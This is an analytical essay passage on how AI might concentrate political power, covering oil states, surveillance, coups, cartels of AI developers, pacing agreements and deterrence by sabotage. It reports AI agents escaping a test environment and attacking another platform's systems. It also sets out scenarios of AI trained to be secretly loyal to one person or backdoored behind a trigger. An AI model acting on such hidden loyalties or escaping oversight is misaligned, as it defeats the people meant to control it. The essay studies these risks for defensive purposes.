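The evidence for the theory is disputed. Clarke and Stone, in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (2008), found that many of its statistical results disappeared when they controlled properly for how democratic each country was. The size of the coalition may therefore explain little that democracy doesn't already explain. Still, the same money divided among fewer supporters gives each of them more. This suggests that if AI let a controlling group manage with fewer supporters, it would pay them lavishly and spend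 less on everyone else.

### What oil states show

Oil is the best historical test of what happens when a government doesn't need most of its people for revenue, because a few thousand workers can produce most of a state's income. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that the ones that depended on oil exports tended to be less democratic, a pattern political scientists call the political resource curse. He suggested that their governments could use oil money to keep taxes low, buy support and pay for large security forces.

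But the Gulf monarchies were already autocratic before they found oil, so comparing them with Sweden proves little. Haber and Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), compared countries with their own past, in some cases as far back as 1800, and found that they did not generally become more authoritarian as they grew more dependent on oil and minerals. Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the resource curse appeared only after the 1970s, when governments seized the profits that foreign companies had been taking.

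*Oil and Autocratic Regime Survival* (2015), by Wright, Frantz and Geddes, found that oil helped dictatorships last, but mainly by protecting them from rival autocrats, perhaps because it paid for larger armies. Oil did not clearly make democracy less likely. So the evidence that independent revenue protects rulers from their own people is weaker than the phrase "resource curse" implies. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one.

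### The claim that AI ends the dependence

Two works from 2025 argue that AI could have a stronger effect than oil. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that governments and companies that earn their money from AI will lose their incentive to invest in people, much as oil states can neglect schools. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people to function. As AI replaces people in each of these areas, people lose influence there and become less able to defend their position in the others.

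*Democracy Isn't Ready for the AI Revolution* describes three ways this could happen: cheaper surveillance, production that needs less human labour, and armies of autonomous weapons. Together, the arguments rest on roughly four premises:

1. Powerful people look after others largely because they need their work, taxes, military service and cooperation.
2. AI will be able to supply all of these at least as well and as cheaply.
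3. Governments and companies will replace people with AI, because those that don't will lose to rivals that do.
4. Laws and elections will not protect people whom the powerful no longer need.

Drago and Laine expect the owners of AI to gain power at everyone else's expense, but Kulveit and colleagues think even the owners could lose control, because competition may force them to leave more and more decisions to AI systems they don't understand. A controlling group that kept everyone else in check could therefore still lose its position to the AI systems it relied on.

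People are treated well only partly because they are needed. Rich democracies spend a large share of their budgets on pensioners, most of whom neither work nor fight. Affection and moral belief explain some of this, but pensioners also vote in large numbers. This suggests that political rights can protect people whose labour nobody needs, at least while other people enforce those rights.

The premise about replacement is plausible where competition is strong. A company that keeps expensive staff may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a general may fear an enemy whose drones react faster than his soldiers. But a group that had already beaten its rivals would face less of this pressure. It could choose to keep people in work, although their jobs would then depend on its goodwill.

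### What people could still withhold

AI in 2026 can't do most physical work, so a group that controls it still needs millions of workers, including many in countries the group doesn't govern. The group can't tax or conscript the engineers who make lithography machines in the Netherlands and chips in Taiwan.

Partial automation could nevertheless remove most people's leverage long before AI can do everything. Suppose a country's power stations and data centres need 100,000 workers, and automation reduces this to 1,000. Only those 1,000 could then shut everything down. The ruler would still depend on them, but could afford to buy their loyalty. An extra $1 million a year for each of them would cost $1 billion, compared with $100 billion for the original workforce.

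Two strikes show that workers have more power when they are hard to replace. In the autumn of 1978, Iranian oil workers cut production from almost 6 million barrels a day to about 1.5 million. The Shah couldn't sell the oil they stopped pumping, and he left the country in January 1979. In August 1981, about 13,000 American air traffic controllers went on strike. President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 of them and kept aircraft flying with supervisors, non-strikers and military controllers. AI could allow many more employers to replace striking workers.

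Writers, scientists and journalists can also withhold the information they produce. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, propose that people who produce information bargain jointly with AI companies over its use. They argue that without such bargaining, people will have less reason to produce the new information that AI systems need. They also want governments to clarify that competition law allows joint bargaining. But a company that already has a copy of a book doesn't need the author's cooperation to keep it, so producers could withhold only new work. This would take effect slowly, and the effect would be weaker still if developers came to rely on AI-generated data.

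Outsiders also have leverage because advanced AI depends on physical sites that they can attack. Data centres can't be hidden, and they need cooling as well as power lines and cables that run for miles through open country. In April 2013, unknown attackers with rifles disabled 17 transformers at a substation near San Jose, California, causing over $15 million of damage that took about a month to repair. But the operator avoided a major blackout by rerouting electricity. Sabotage can do harm, but it rarely gives the saboteurs control of anything, and a group with only a few dozen essential sites could guard them heavily.

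Votes are still the strongest form of leverage in democracies. The companies that own most AI compute have to obey laws made by elected politicians, and local voters can stop them from building data centres. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local opposition to data centres, reported in 2025 that campaigns had helped block or delay American projects worth $64 billion. But an election matters only if officials, police and soldiers act on the result, and a group that had replaced them with AI could ignore it.

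Most of the excluded population can't vote on who controls American AI, because Americans make up about 4% of the world's people. The other 96% can put pressure on their own governments, and a government's leverage depends on what it can offer or threaten.

### Whether AI makes repression work

The best evidence on AI and unrest comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) matched reports of local protests, demands and threats with nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. They looked for purchases by police and other security agencies from facial-recognition companies.

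They first tested whether unrest leads to purchases. When unrest in a prefecture (a large administrative district) rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much a quantity typically varies, purchases in the next quarter rose by 0.20 standard deviations. Police might buy cameras for other reasons, so the researchers repeated the test using only the changes in unrest predicted by local weather and by protests elsewhere in China on the same day. The effect was then larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

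Testing whether the technology works was harder, because places with more unrest buy more of it. Beraja and colleagues compared how places with different amounts of AI responded to weather that tends to bring people onto the streets. In a place with an average amount of AI, a one standard deviation increase in such weather raised unrest by 0.92 to 0.95. Each additional standard deviation of accumulated AI reduced this effect by 0.23 to 0.27, roughly a quarter. AI that hospitals, schools and other public bodies had bought made no such difference, which suggests that police use of the technology was responsible for the reduction.

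This is good evidence that facial recognition helps prevent local unrest, but the effect is moderate and uncertain. Two of the four estimates are statistically significant only at the lenient 10% level. Even a place with two standard deviations more AI than average would see about half the usual rise in unrest. The data also come from news reports, so the result could partly reflect less reporting where the police are better equipped. The researchers argue, however, that China doesn't generally censor news of local unrest. They also do not think China's stability rests mainly on AI.

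The same study found that police forces hired fewer people after buying AI, and that a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks. Companies that won contracts after unrest had produced about 49% more software two years later, including products for commercial customers. Spending on repression can therefore fund better AI, which helps with further repression.

Whether this cycle continues may depend on how well surveillance works. In *AI-tocracy dynamics*, Gomes (2026) models a government that stays in power by investing in digital surveillance. Harsh rule and rapid progress in AI can persist together if the surveillance works well, but if it works badly, harsher rule comes with declining technology, output and welfare. These numerical results from a model show that both outcomes are possible, but not which one real governments face.

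*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) argues that a perfect police state is mathematically impossible because surveillance will always work badly at finding unknown opponents. Suppose a system is 99% accurate and one citizen in 10,000 is a real threat. In a city of a million, it flags 99 of the 100 threats, but also 9,999 innocent people. If the police pursue everyone it flags, they make enemies of thousands. If they raise the threshold for flagging someone, they miss more real opponents.

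That conclusion is too strong. A second, independent check with the same accuracy would leave about 98 real threats and 100 innocent people, and a third would leave about 97 and one. Real checks are seldom independent, since they often draw on the same phone records and camera footage, but AI could make it much cheaper to investigate each suspect carefully. The 9,999 false accusations also matter less to a government that doesn't rely on its citizens' work and goodwill, which may simply detain everyone accused.

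Their other objections are more persuasive. People who know a system is watching them change their routes, invent new slang and leave their phones at home, so last year's data become less useful for predicting what they will do. Local officials also report what their superiors want to hear. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned depositors' Covid health codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest about frozen bank accounts. An AI system trained on such records would mistake people who had annoyed officials for people who carried the virus.

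Surveillance has also failed to prevent very large protests. Demonstrations against Covid controls spread across China in November 2022, and on 7 December the government announced its broadest relaxation of the rules since the pandemic began, though it also detained some protesters. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that in Iran, cameras that detected women without headscarves failed to stop them from defying the law. In January 2026 millions of people protested in all 31 of Iran's provinces. The regime, which may have killed more than 30,000 people, survived by shooting protesters and using foreign militias, so it still depended on men who were willing to fire.

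### The record of mass resistance

Peaceful campaigns have often succeeded because soldiers refused to fire. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that sought to remove a government, end an occupation or win independence. Non-violent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 26% for violent ones. Peaceful campaigns attracted more people, partly because joining was less dangerous, and a large and varied crowd is more likely to include friends and relatives of soldiers and officials.

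A peaceful revolt is also worthwhile at a lower chance of success than a violent one, because it destroys less. If the elite take 70% of income, a campaign that destroys 10% of output needs a 33% chance of success to be worthwhile, compared with 50% for one that destroys 40%.

The actual chance of success has fallen to about that level. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth reported that 65% of nonviolent revolutions succeeded in the 1990s, but fewer than 34% of those since 2010. The success rate of violent ones fell to 8%. These figures probably overstate the chance in a closely watched country, because they leave out movements that the police broke up before they grew large enough to be counted.

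AI probably doesn't explain most of the fall. Governments have learned from one another how to divide and discredit movements, but Chenoweth gives more weight to changes in the movements themselves. At its peak, the average campaign involved 2.7% of the population in the 1990s but only 1.3% after 2010. Campaigners also rely more on street demonstrations, which social media make easy to organise, and less on strikes, which take longer to prepare but put more pressure on the government. Better organisation could reverse part of this decline, though strikes would be less effective against employers who no longer needed the strikers.

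Even a large movement can fail if the police and soldiers facing it have no ties to it. Chenoweth lists Bahrain's 2011 uprising as a rare campaign that failed although more than 3.5% of the population took part. The monarchy had recruited many of its police from abroad, and Saudi Arabia sent about 1,000 soldiers to support it. Automated police could give a ruler the same protection without foreign recruits or a neighbour's troops.

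## Splits within the controlling group

Rulers who keep their population under control can still lose power to the people who help them rule. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, the political scientist Milan Svolik identified 316 authoritarian leaders who lost office by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, a count that excludes natural deaths, elections, hereditary successions and votes by a ruling body. He could clearly establish how 303 of them lost office.

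| How the leader fell | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Insiders here are members of the leader's inner circle, the government or the security forces. Removals by insiders and popular uprisings overlap a little. For example, Romania's Nicolae Ceaușescu fell to a popular uprising in 1989, but only after the army refused to keep using force against the crowds.

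A ruling group can also keep control after removing its leader. Leonid Brezhnev and his allies removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964, and the Communist Party ruled the Soviet Union for another 27 years. So the data show that colleagues are the greatest threat to a single ruler, but they are weaker evidence that ruling groups destroy themselves.

### Why power-sharing fails

Dictatorships have no independent authority that can make a ruler keep a bargain with his allies. In Svolik's account, the allies' only effective threat is to remove him, and they can't be sure that an attempt would succeed. If a ruler takes 5% of his allies' income, few of them would risk execution over so little. But if he does it ten times, they have lost 40%, and he may have spent the money on guards who answer only to him.

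Svolik distinguishes contested autocrats, whose allies can still threaten them, from established autocrats, whose allies no longer can. Few rulers become established, but those who do tend to last, as Fidel Castro did in Cuba for half a century. Their rule usually ends for reasons other than removal by their allies. A foreign invasion ended Saddam Hussein's rule, an uprising ended Muammar Gaddafi's, and a stroke ended Stalin's.

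Councils and politburos can help a ruler's allies keep their share of power. Regular meetings with fixed rules make it obvious when the ruler takes more than he agreed to, and they stop allies from starting a coup over a misunderstanding. Svolik finds that such institutions make ruling coalitions more stable, but only if the allies could remove a ruler who broke the rules. In China, collective leadership worked under Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao, who led evenly balanced coalitions, but it failed to restrain Mao Zedong and Deng Xiaoping, who had much larger followings than anyone around them. China has since abolished its limit on presidential terms, in 2018, and Xi Jinping has stayed in office, which supports Svolik's finding.

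Formal power was not enough at OpenAI either, because the board couldn't run the company without its staff. In November 2023 the board used its authority to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees sided with him and threatened to leave, and he was back within five days.

### Peace through shared privilege

Armed elites often live together peacefully for long periods. North, Wallis and Weingast explain why in *Violence and Social Orders* (2009). In societies they call limited access orders, powerful factions divide up the economy and keep everyone else out, for instance by reserving trade licences for themselves. Each faction earns rents, income above what it could earn under open competition. In a World Bank paper, North, Wallis and colleagues argue that outbreaks of violence reduce these rents, so the factions usually have a reason to keep the peace.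 This suggests why the elites in Fortress World might unite instead of fighting one another, which the scenario left unexplained.

Suppose two factions each earn 50 from a port, and a fight would destroy 40 of the combined 100. The winner would get the remaining 60 and the loser nothing, so a faction would gain on average by attacking only if its chance of winning were above 83%. If one faction becomes that strong, the other has to offer it a larger share or expect an attack.

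AI could make fighting much less destructive. A faction could take over a data centre by locking its rivals out of the computers, which would leave every chip working. If the fight destroyed only 5 of the 100, a 53% chance of winning would be enough to make fighting worthwhile. A group whose wealth consists of chips and models may therefore be more likely to split than one whose wealth would be destroyed in a civil war.

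### Too many people who want to rule

Peter Turchin argues in *End Times* (2023) that societies become unstable when too many people compete for elite positions, which he calls elite overproduction. If there are 100 posts and the number of candidates rises from 110 to 200, the number who miss out rises from 10 to 100. Some of them have the money, education and contacts to organise a revolt. Turchin thinks they are most dangerous when ordinary people are also getting poorer and the state is short of money.

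In 2010 Turchin forecast in *Nature* that political instability in the United States would grow over the next decade, and it did. But one correct forecast is weak evidence for a theory meant to cover centuries. The theory is also hard to test, because "elite" has to mean landowners in one period and law graduates in another, and a researcher can choose the measure that fits best. The sociologist Dingxin Zhao, a former insect ecologist like Turchin, told *The Atlantic* in 2020 that people use strategy and ideology in ways that a model borrowed from biology doesn't capture.

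Selectorate theory predicts almost the opposite, that supporters should be more loyal when a ruler can easily replace them. Both could be right, because having many possible replacements makes insiders afraid of losing their positions but also supplies the opposition with capable leaders. If AI took over the work of senior officials and engineers, a controlling group would have fewer positions to offer, and many of the people it dropped would know how its systems worked.

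### AI developers as a cartel

Several companies that jointly kept advanced AI scarce would resemble a cartel, in which firms agree not to compete. Suppose $n$ equal firms sell the same product and together earn a profit of $\pi$ a year at an agreed price. Each gets $\pi/n$. A firm that charges slightly less wins every customer and earns the whole of $\pi$ for a year, after which the others cut their prices until nobody makes a profit. Let $\delta$ be how much a firm values next year's profit compared with this year's, so that a patient firm has a $\delta$ close to 1. Keeping the agreement pays if

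$$\frac{\pi/n}{1-\delta} \ge \pi, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \delta \ge 1 - \frac{1}{n}.$$

A larger cartel is harder to hold together because each member has a smaller share to lose and more to gain by cheating. For a cartel of three firms to hold, each must value next year's profit at least 67% as much as this year's. With ten firms, the threshold rises to 90%.

Cheating is also more tempting if the others take a long time to notice. If they take $k$ years to notice, the condition becomes $\delta^k \ge 1 - 1/n$. Three firms that need two years to discover cheating have to value next year's profit at least 0.82 times as much as this year's, instead of 0.67 times.

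The threat of punishment works only if the cheat is still weak enough to punish. Suppose AI developers agree to slow down and one of them secretly carries on. With probability $q$ it gains such a lead that it takes the whole market for good, and otherwise the others punish it as before. Keeping the agreement now pays only if

$$\delta \ge \frac{1 - 1/n}{1-q}.$$

| Number of firms | No chance of a permanent lead | 5% chance | 10% chance | 20% chance |
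|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.93 | impossible |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.95 | impossible | impossible |

Once the chance that cheating gives a firm a permanent lead reaches $1/n$, the firms cannot sustain the agreement, however patient they are. If cheating were certain to win, a firm would choose between having the whole market forever and having a fraction of it forever, so more patient firms would have even more reason to cheat.

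This calculation treats winning as safe for the winner. If winners lost control of their own AI half the time, winning would be worth about half as much, and the agreement could hold even if a permanent lead were about twice as likely. Companies that sincerely fear the technology should therefore find it easier to cooperate than companies that don't.

Levenstein and Suslow reviewed many studies of cartels in *What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006) and found that cartels last about five years on average, though some collapse within a year and others survive for decades. Cheating sometimes ended them, but new competitors and changing market conditions were bigger problems. An AI cartel would face both problems, since outsiders are only months behind on public measures and the product changes several times a year.

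### What the companies have promised

The leading developers haven't agreed to restrict AI together, but in September 2026 some of their leaders called for slowing it down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that safety work needed time to catch up with capabilities. One of his reasons was that AI had started to speed up AI research. Another, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, was a July incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and hundreds attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

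Amodei proposed that independent evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries then coordinate their pace, and that governments eventually extend this to rivals such as China. Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, replied "Dario is right" but, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out, offered no specific policy. Neither Altman nor Musk promised to slow down by any particular amount.

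Critics saw the proposal as a way for the leaders to protect their position. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that costly rules would crush new companies and help established ones like Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Even if Amodei is sincere, an agreement that keeps companies in their current positions benefits the leader most, so those further behind have a reason to refuse it or demand something in return.

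American antitrust law is a further obstacle to an agreement between competing AI companies to slow development. A court could treat such an agreement as an illegal restriction of output, according to Holland & Knight, and existing exemptions give only partial protection. The companies would like a wider exemption, which *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls "a ruse". Unlike a dictator's allies, the companies have an independent authority that could enforce their agreements, but that authority may forbid an agreement to slow development.

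Anthropic has gone furthest in admitting evaluators. In October, its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from the nonprofit METR had started to receive employee-like access. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, the team's six members can publish their findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can remove only passages in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly if it thinks the cuts are excessive. Anthropic generally withholds the design of its models because METR's staff may also work with Anthropic's competitors.

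The evaluators' independence is open to dispute. The American Conservative points out that METR gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. It also reports that Anthropic is paying another of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years. That much money might make Accenture hesitate to publish a damaging report.

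OpenAI has kept its promise only in part. On 16 November it signed agreements with four outside organisations, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of what Altman promised in September. Apollo's team has four months and Transluce's has six weeks. METR's first assessment covers a single training run. The evaluators can't read the company's internal chat, and none of them is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House accord, and said each evaluator would get the access its task required.

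These details affect how quickly a company could discover that a rival had broken an agreement. An evaluator who sees everything might notice within weeks that a company was secretly training a larger model, while one who sees only a single training run might never notice. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned in September that such evaluations could achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies ignored their findings. Evaluators currently look for dangerous behaviour by AI systems, and there is no agreed speed limit for them to check.

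The White House accord, which six companies signed on 29 September, is voluntary. It calls for internal controls, outside audits and scrutiny by company boards. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December the signatories agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have a board committee meet by then. In early December it was too soon to know whether the companies would meet these deadlines. Meeting them would not require a company to slow its training of new models.

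### Dissent among employees

Employees can reveal what their companies want to keep secret. On 1 October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, the company says they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information and denies that it punished them for raising safety concerns. The three dispute this and say they had warned colleagues about new model designs that could make AI systems more capable but harder to understand or control.

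They also feared that OpenAI would retreat from its promise on evaluators, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI denied that it would, but the narrow agreements it signed in November suggest the fear was reasonable. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, other employees may now be more careful about talking to outsiders.

Public dissent doesn't bind anyone to act, and it has not split either leading company. OpenAI carried on after the three researchers lost their jobs. But in 2023 almost all its staff threatened to leave, which forced the company to take back its chief executive within days. Employees therefore have power over their leaders when they act together, but only while the company needs them to build its models.

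### How AI could end shared control

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how leaders could end that dependence in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They consider AI that surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers. No such system exists yet, but they argue that one could let a very small group, or even one person, seize a country.

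The most direct way is to replace people with AI that is loyal to one leader. A president could insist that military robots obey him as commander-in-chief, and in a crisis the army might deploy them before anyone had decided how they should respond to illegal orders. The robots might then follow illegal orders that soldiers would sometimes refuse. He would not need to automate the whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

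A leader could also hide AI systems' loyalty to him. Suppose the head of an AI company has replaced most of his researchers with AI systems that follow his instructions. He orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and that generation does the same to its successors. Years later the army buys robots that one of these systems helped design. The robots pass every test and obey their officers until the company head tells them not to. Researchers have trained simple models that hide their aims until a trigger appears, but today's deceptions take a lot of technical work to create and are easy to discover. Detection will also improve, though auditors may struggle if their own AI is much weaker than the company's.

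Exclusive access to the best models makes both methods easier. A few executives or officials could keep the strongest systems for themselves on grounds of security, then use them to plan a takeover or hack the army's existing weapons. If AI also did the research, hardly anyone else would know how capable these systems were.

These methods would work against fellow rulers as well as against a democracy. In Svolik's account, a ruler becomes an established autocrat through a series of small power grabs, any of which his allies might resist. An AI-enabled coup could make him one in a day. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar add that he could then replace even his closest allies with loyal AI, leaving no insiders able to remove him.

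Suppose a ruler runs a 6% risk of forced removal each year, and insiders account for two thirds of it, as they did in Svolik's data. Without insiders, the risk falls to 2%, and the half-life of his rule rises from 11 years to 34. Loyal AI police and soldiers could also reduce the risk of an uprising. AI could therefore make shared rule more likely to end while helping whoever won stay in power longer.

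But a ruler who relied on one AI system would have a new weakness. Human guards usually desert a few at a time, which gives a ruler some warning. Copies of the same model share the same flaws, so an attacker who found a way to turn one copy against the ruler might turn them all at once. The ruler would also have to trust whoever trained the model, unless he could check it himself.

Fear of hidden loyalties in a group's AI could break up the group even if nobody had created any. If five leaders each have an independent 5% chance of having tampered with the AI, there is a 23% chance that at least one of them has. Each then has a reason to act before the others. To protect democracies, Forethought recommends auditing AI for hidden loyalties, buying military AI from several suppliers, and never letting one person direct enough of it to stage a coup. A small ruling group would need much the same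 rules to stay together.

### A committee in charge of superintelligence

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a fictional forecast of rapid AI progress with two endings. In one, an American company builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) that obeys a committee of company leaders and government officials. The committee uses its extraordinary power mostly well, releasing AI to the public and presiding over a boom. This outcome depends on the members staying together and behaving decently, but the scenario could as easily have had one of them push out the rest.

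*Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2008) models when such a group would hold together. It assumes that members who together hold more than half of the group's power can expel the rest, and that members cannot make binding promises. If members have nearly equal power, a group of two does not last, because the slightly stronger member expels the other. A group of three is stable. Any two could expel the third, but the weaker of the two would then be expelled, and so refuses. Groups of four, five or six shrink to three. A group of seven is stable again, because three members are too few to expel the other four, and a larger majority would itself later shrink to three.

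If the committee in *AI 2027* had ten members of nearly equal power, seven would expel the other three and then stop. So a small committee can be stable without goodwill, as long as its members think ahead. But this result fails if one member has more than half the power, because he can then expel everyone else. A member who secretly had the AI's loyalty would be in that position, and the company's leaders would have had the best opportunity to arrange that loyalty during training.

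The committee could try to prevent this by building the AI to obey only the committee as a whole and to refuse any change of membership that was not unanimous. The AI would then be the independent enforcer that dictatorships have always lacked. Nobody could force a member out, but when a member died, the others would have to agree on a replacement. The officials on the committee would also need their own experts who could examine how the company had trained the AI. Otherwise they would have only the company's word that it obeyed all the members equally.

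## Attack and resistance by rival states

Even if a ruling committee stayed united, rival states might attack it before its AI made it too strong to resist. Foreign intervention brought down only 5% of the fallen dictators in Svolik's data, but hardly any of them were about to gain power over every other country, as a group close to sole control of advanced AI would be.

### Why a state may attack before it weakens

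War destroys things the two sides could have shared, so there is usually some settlement both would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states sometimes fight anyway. One of his answers is a commitment problem like that between elites and citizens. A rising state can promise not to exploit its strength later, but there is no world government to enforce the promise. Its rival may therefore start a preventive war, fighting now because it expects to be weaker later.

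Suppose states A and B dispute something worth 1 a year, and the winner of a war would keep all of it for good. A would win a war this year with probability $p_1$. Next year the probability rises to $p_2$ and stays there. War costs B an amount $c_B$, and $\delta$ is how much B values next year's income compared with this year's. In Fearon's model, B attacks now if

$$\delta p_2 - p_1 > c_B(1-\delta)^2.$$

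The inequality compares fighting now with the best offer B could believe. A can give B everything this year, but from next year B will be weaker and will get only as much as it could then win by fighting.

Let $\delta$ be 0.95, $c_B$ be 1 (one year of the disputed income) and $p_1$ be 50%. If A's chance of winning rises slowly, to 51% next year, the left side is −0.0155 and the right side is 0.0025, so B doesn't attack. To keep the peace, A has to give B 64% of the disputed income this year, instead of the 45% B would accept if the balance of power were steady. A could keep gaining one percentage point a year for 40 years and reach a 90% chance of winning without a war.

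If A's chance jumps to 90% in one year, the left side is 0.355 and B attacks. Fighting now is worth 9 to B, while A's best offer is worth less than 2. With these numbers, any rise of more than about three percentage points in the first year leads to war.

Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) found the same mechanism behind several kinds of conflict, including surprise attacks and disputes over territory that would strengthen its owner. In each, a large and rapid shift in power prevents the sides from agreeing on a division that both would still respect afterwards.

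The result also depends on the cost of war. If fighting cost B more than nine years' worth of the disputed income, B would do better to take one year's payment and then lose everything. A nuclear war would cost far more than that, which makes open attack on a nuclear power unlikely even when its strength is about to jump. Even against a weaker opponent, fear of a sudden shift has not always led to war. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) notes that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It didn't do so, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

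### Deterrence by sabotage

Sabotage carries much less risk than war, so a state might use it where it would never invade. AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, argue that rivals would sabotage any state's bid for sole control of superintelligence, because they would be in danger whether the bidder succeeded or lost control of its AI. A state that expected this would not make the attempt. They call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

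The argument needs three premises:

1. Rivals can see the bid in time.
2. They can disable it.
3. They can do so without starting a wider war.

Hendrycks and colleagues say that rival states could detect the bid by spying, since a spy needs only one unknown security flaw in Slack or the iPhone to watch most AI companies. Jason Ross Arnold objects, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), that states would find it much harder to follow each other's progress. Satellites can find a data centre, but one that serves customers looks the same from above as one full of AI systems designing their successors. Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections, perhaps by AI systems that would examine a project's code and report only whether it broke the rules, though they admit that such inspectors are speculative.

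Poor information could also cause attacks on projects that don't exist. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue that if a state could always see its rival arming, the threat of attack would usually deter the rival. Preventive wars happen when a state can't be sure whether its rival is arming, as in 2003, when the United States invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that Iraq no longer had. AI companies leak, but a rival would need to know what their unreleased models could do, and rumours of a breakthrough might be worse than no information.

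Rival states could disable an AI project in many ways. Insiders could corrupt the training data, or hackers could quietly spoil a training run, and the failure might look like bad luck because training results are hard to predict. If these methods failed, a state could attack the data centre's cooling or power supply, or as a last resort fire missiles at it. Building the data centre underground would protect it from missiles, but Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that construction would take three to five times as long and that total costs could reach several hundred billion dollars.

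*Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers deterrence promising but argues that sabotage would probably only delay AI progress. Past attacks on nuclear programmes support this. The computer worm Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009, but Iran later installed many more. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq expanded its nuclear work in secret. An AI project could recover even faster if it kept copies of its weights elsewhere.

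A delay can still be worth a lot. In the example above, B gets 45% of the disputed income while power is even and 5% once A is dominant. Sabotage that postpones the change by a year therefore gains B 40% of that year's disputed income, and B can try again the following year. Hendrycks and colleagues add that a state could threaten targets unrelated to AI if the project itself were too well protected.

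However, secret sabotage is a poor deterrent. A state that blames its failed training run on bad luck doesn't learn that its rival is willing to sabotage the next one. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that each side's readiness to attack must be common knowledge, but the more openly a state sabotages its rival, the more pressure the rival faces to retaliate.

*Against racing to AGI* treats retaliation as the main danger and warns that if projects became resistant to hacking and other sabotage, rivals would have only the threat of missiles left. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that states can agree in advance on a ladder of responses, from spying up to missile strikes, and build data centres far from cities. They also want states to develop better cyberattacks so that they never need missiles. These measures would reduce the risk, but the ladder helps only if both sides interpret it the same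 way. An attack on a power plant that supplies a data centre may also cut off power to a hospital, and the victim may not see it as a limited response.

AI could also leave leaders less time to think. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calculates that the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours if events had moved ten times faster. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that a one-day deadline would have led to a different and much riskier choice.

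The premise that a state can disable a rival's project is the most plausible of the three, at least while frontier training needs huge data centres. The other two are less plausible, and both are weaker when a state is unsure what its rival is building, because it is then also more likely to mistake an accident for an attack.

Even if all three hold, deterrence wouldn't end concentrated control. Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the standoff to last decades. They hope it would give states time to agree on inspections and then to develop superintelligence slowly, under joint supervision. Meanwhile, the great powers would keep AI chips and dangerous models from terrorists and small hostile states. A few governments, rather than one, would then control the technology, and they would face the same temptation to cheat as companies in an AI cartel.

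### Winning before anyone can respond

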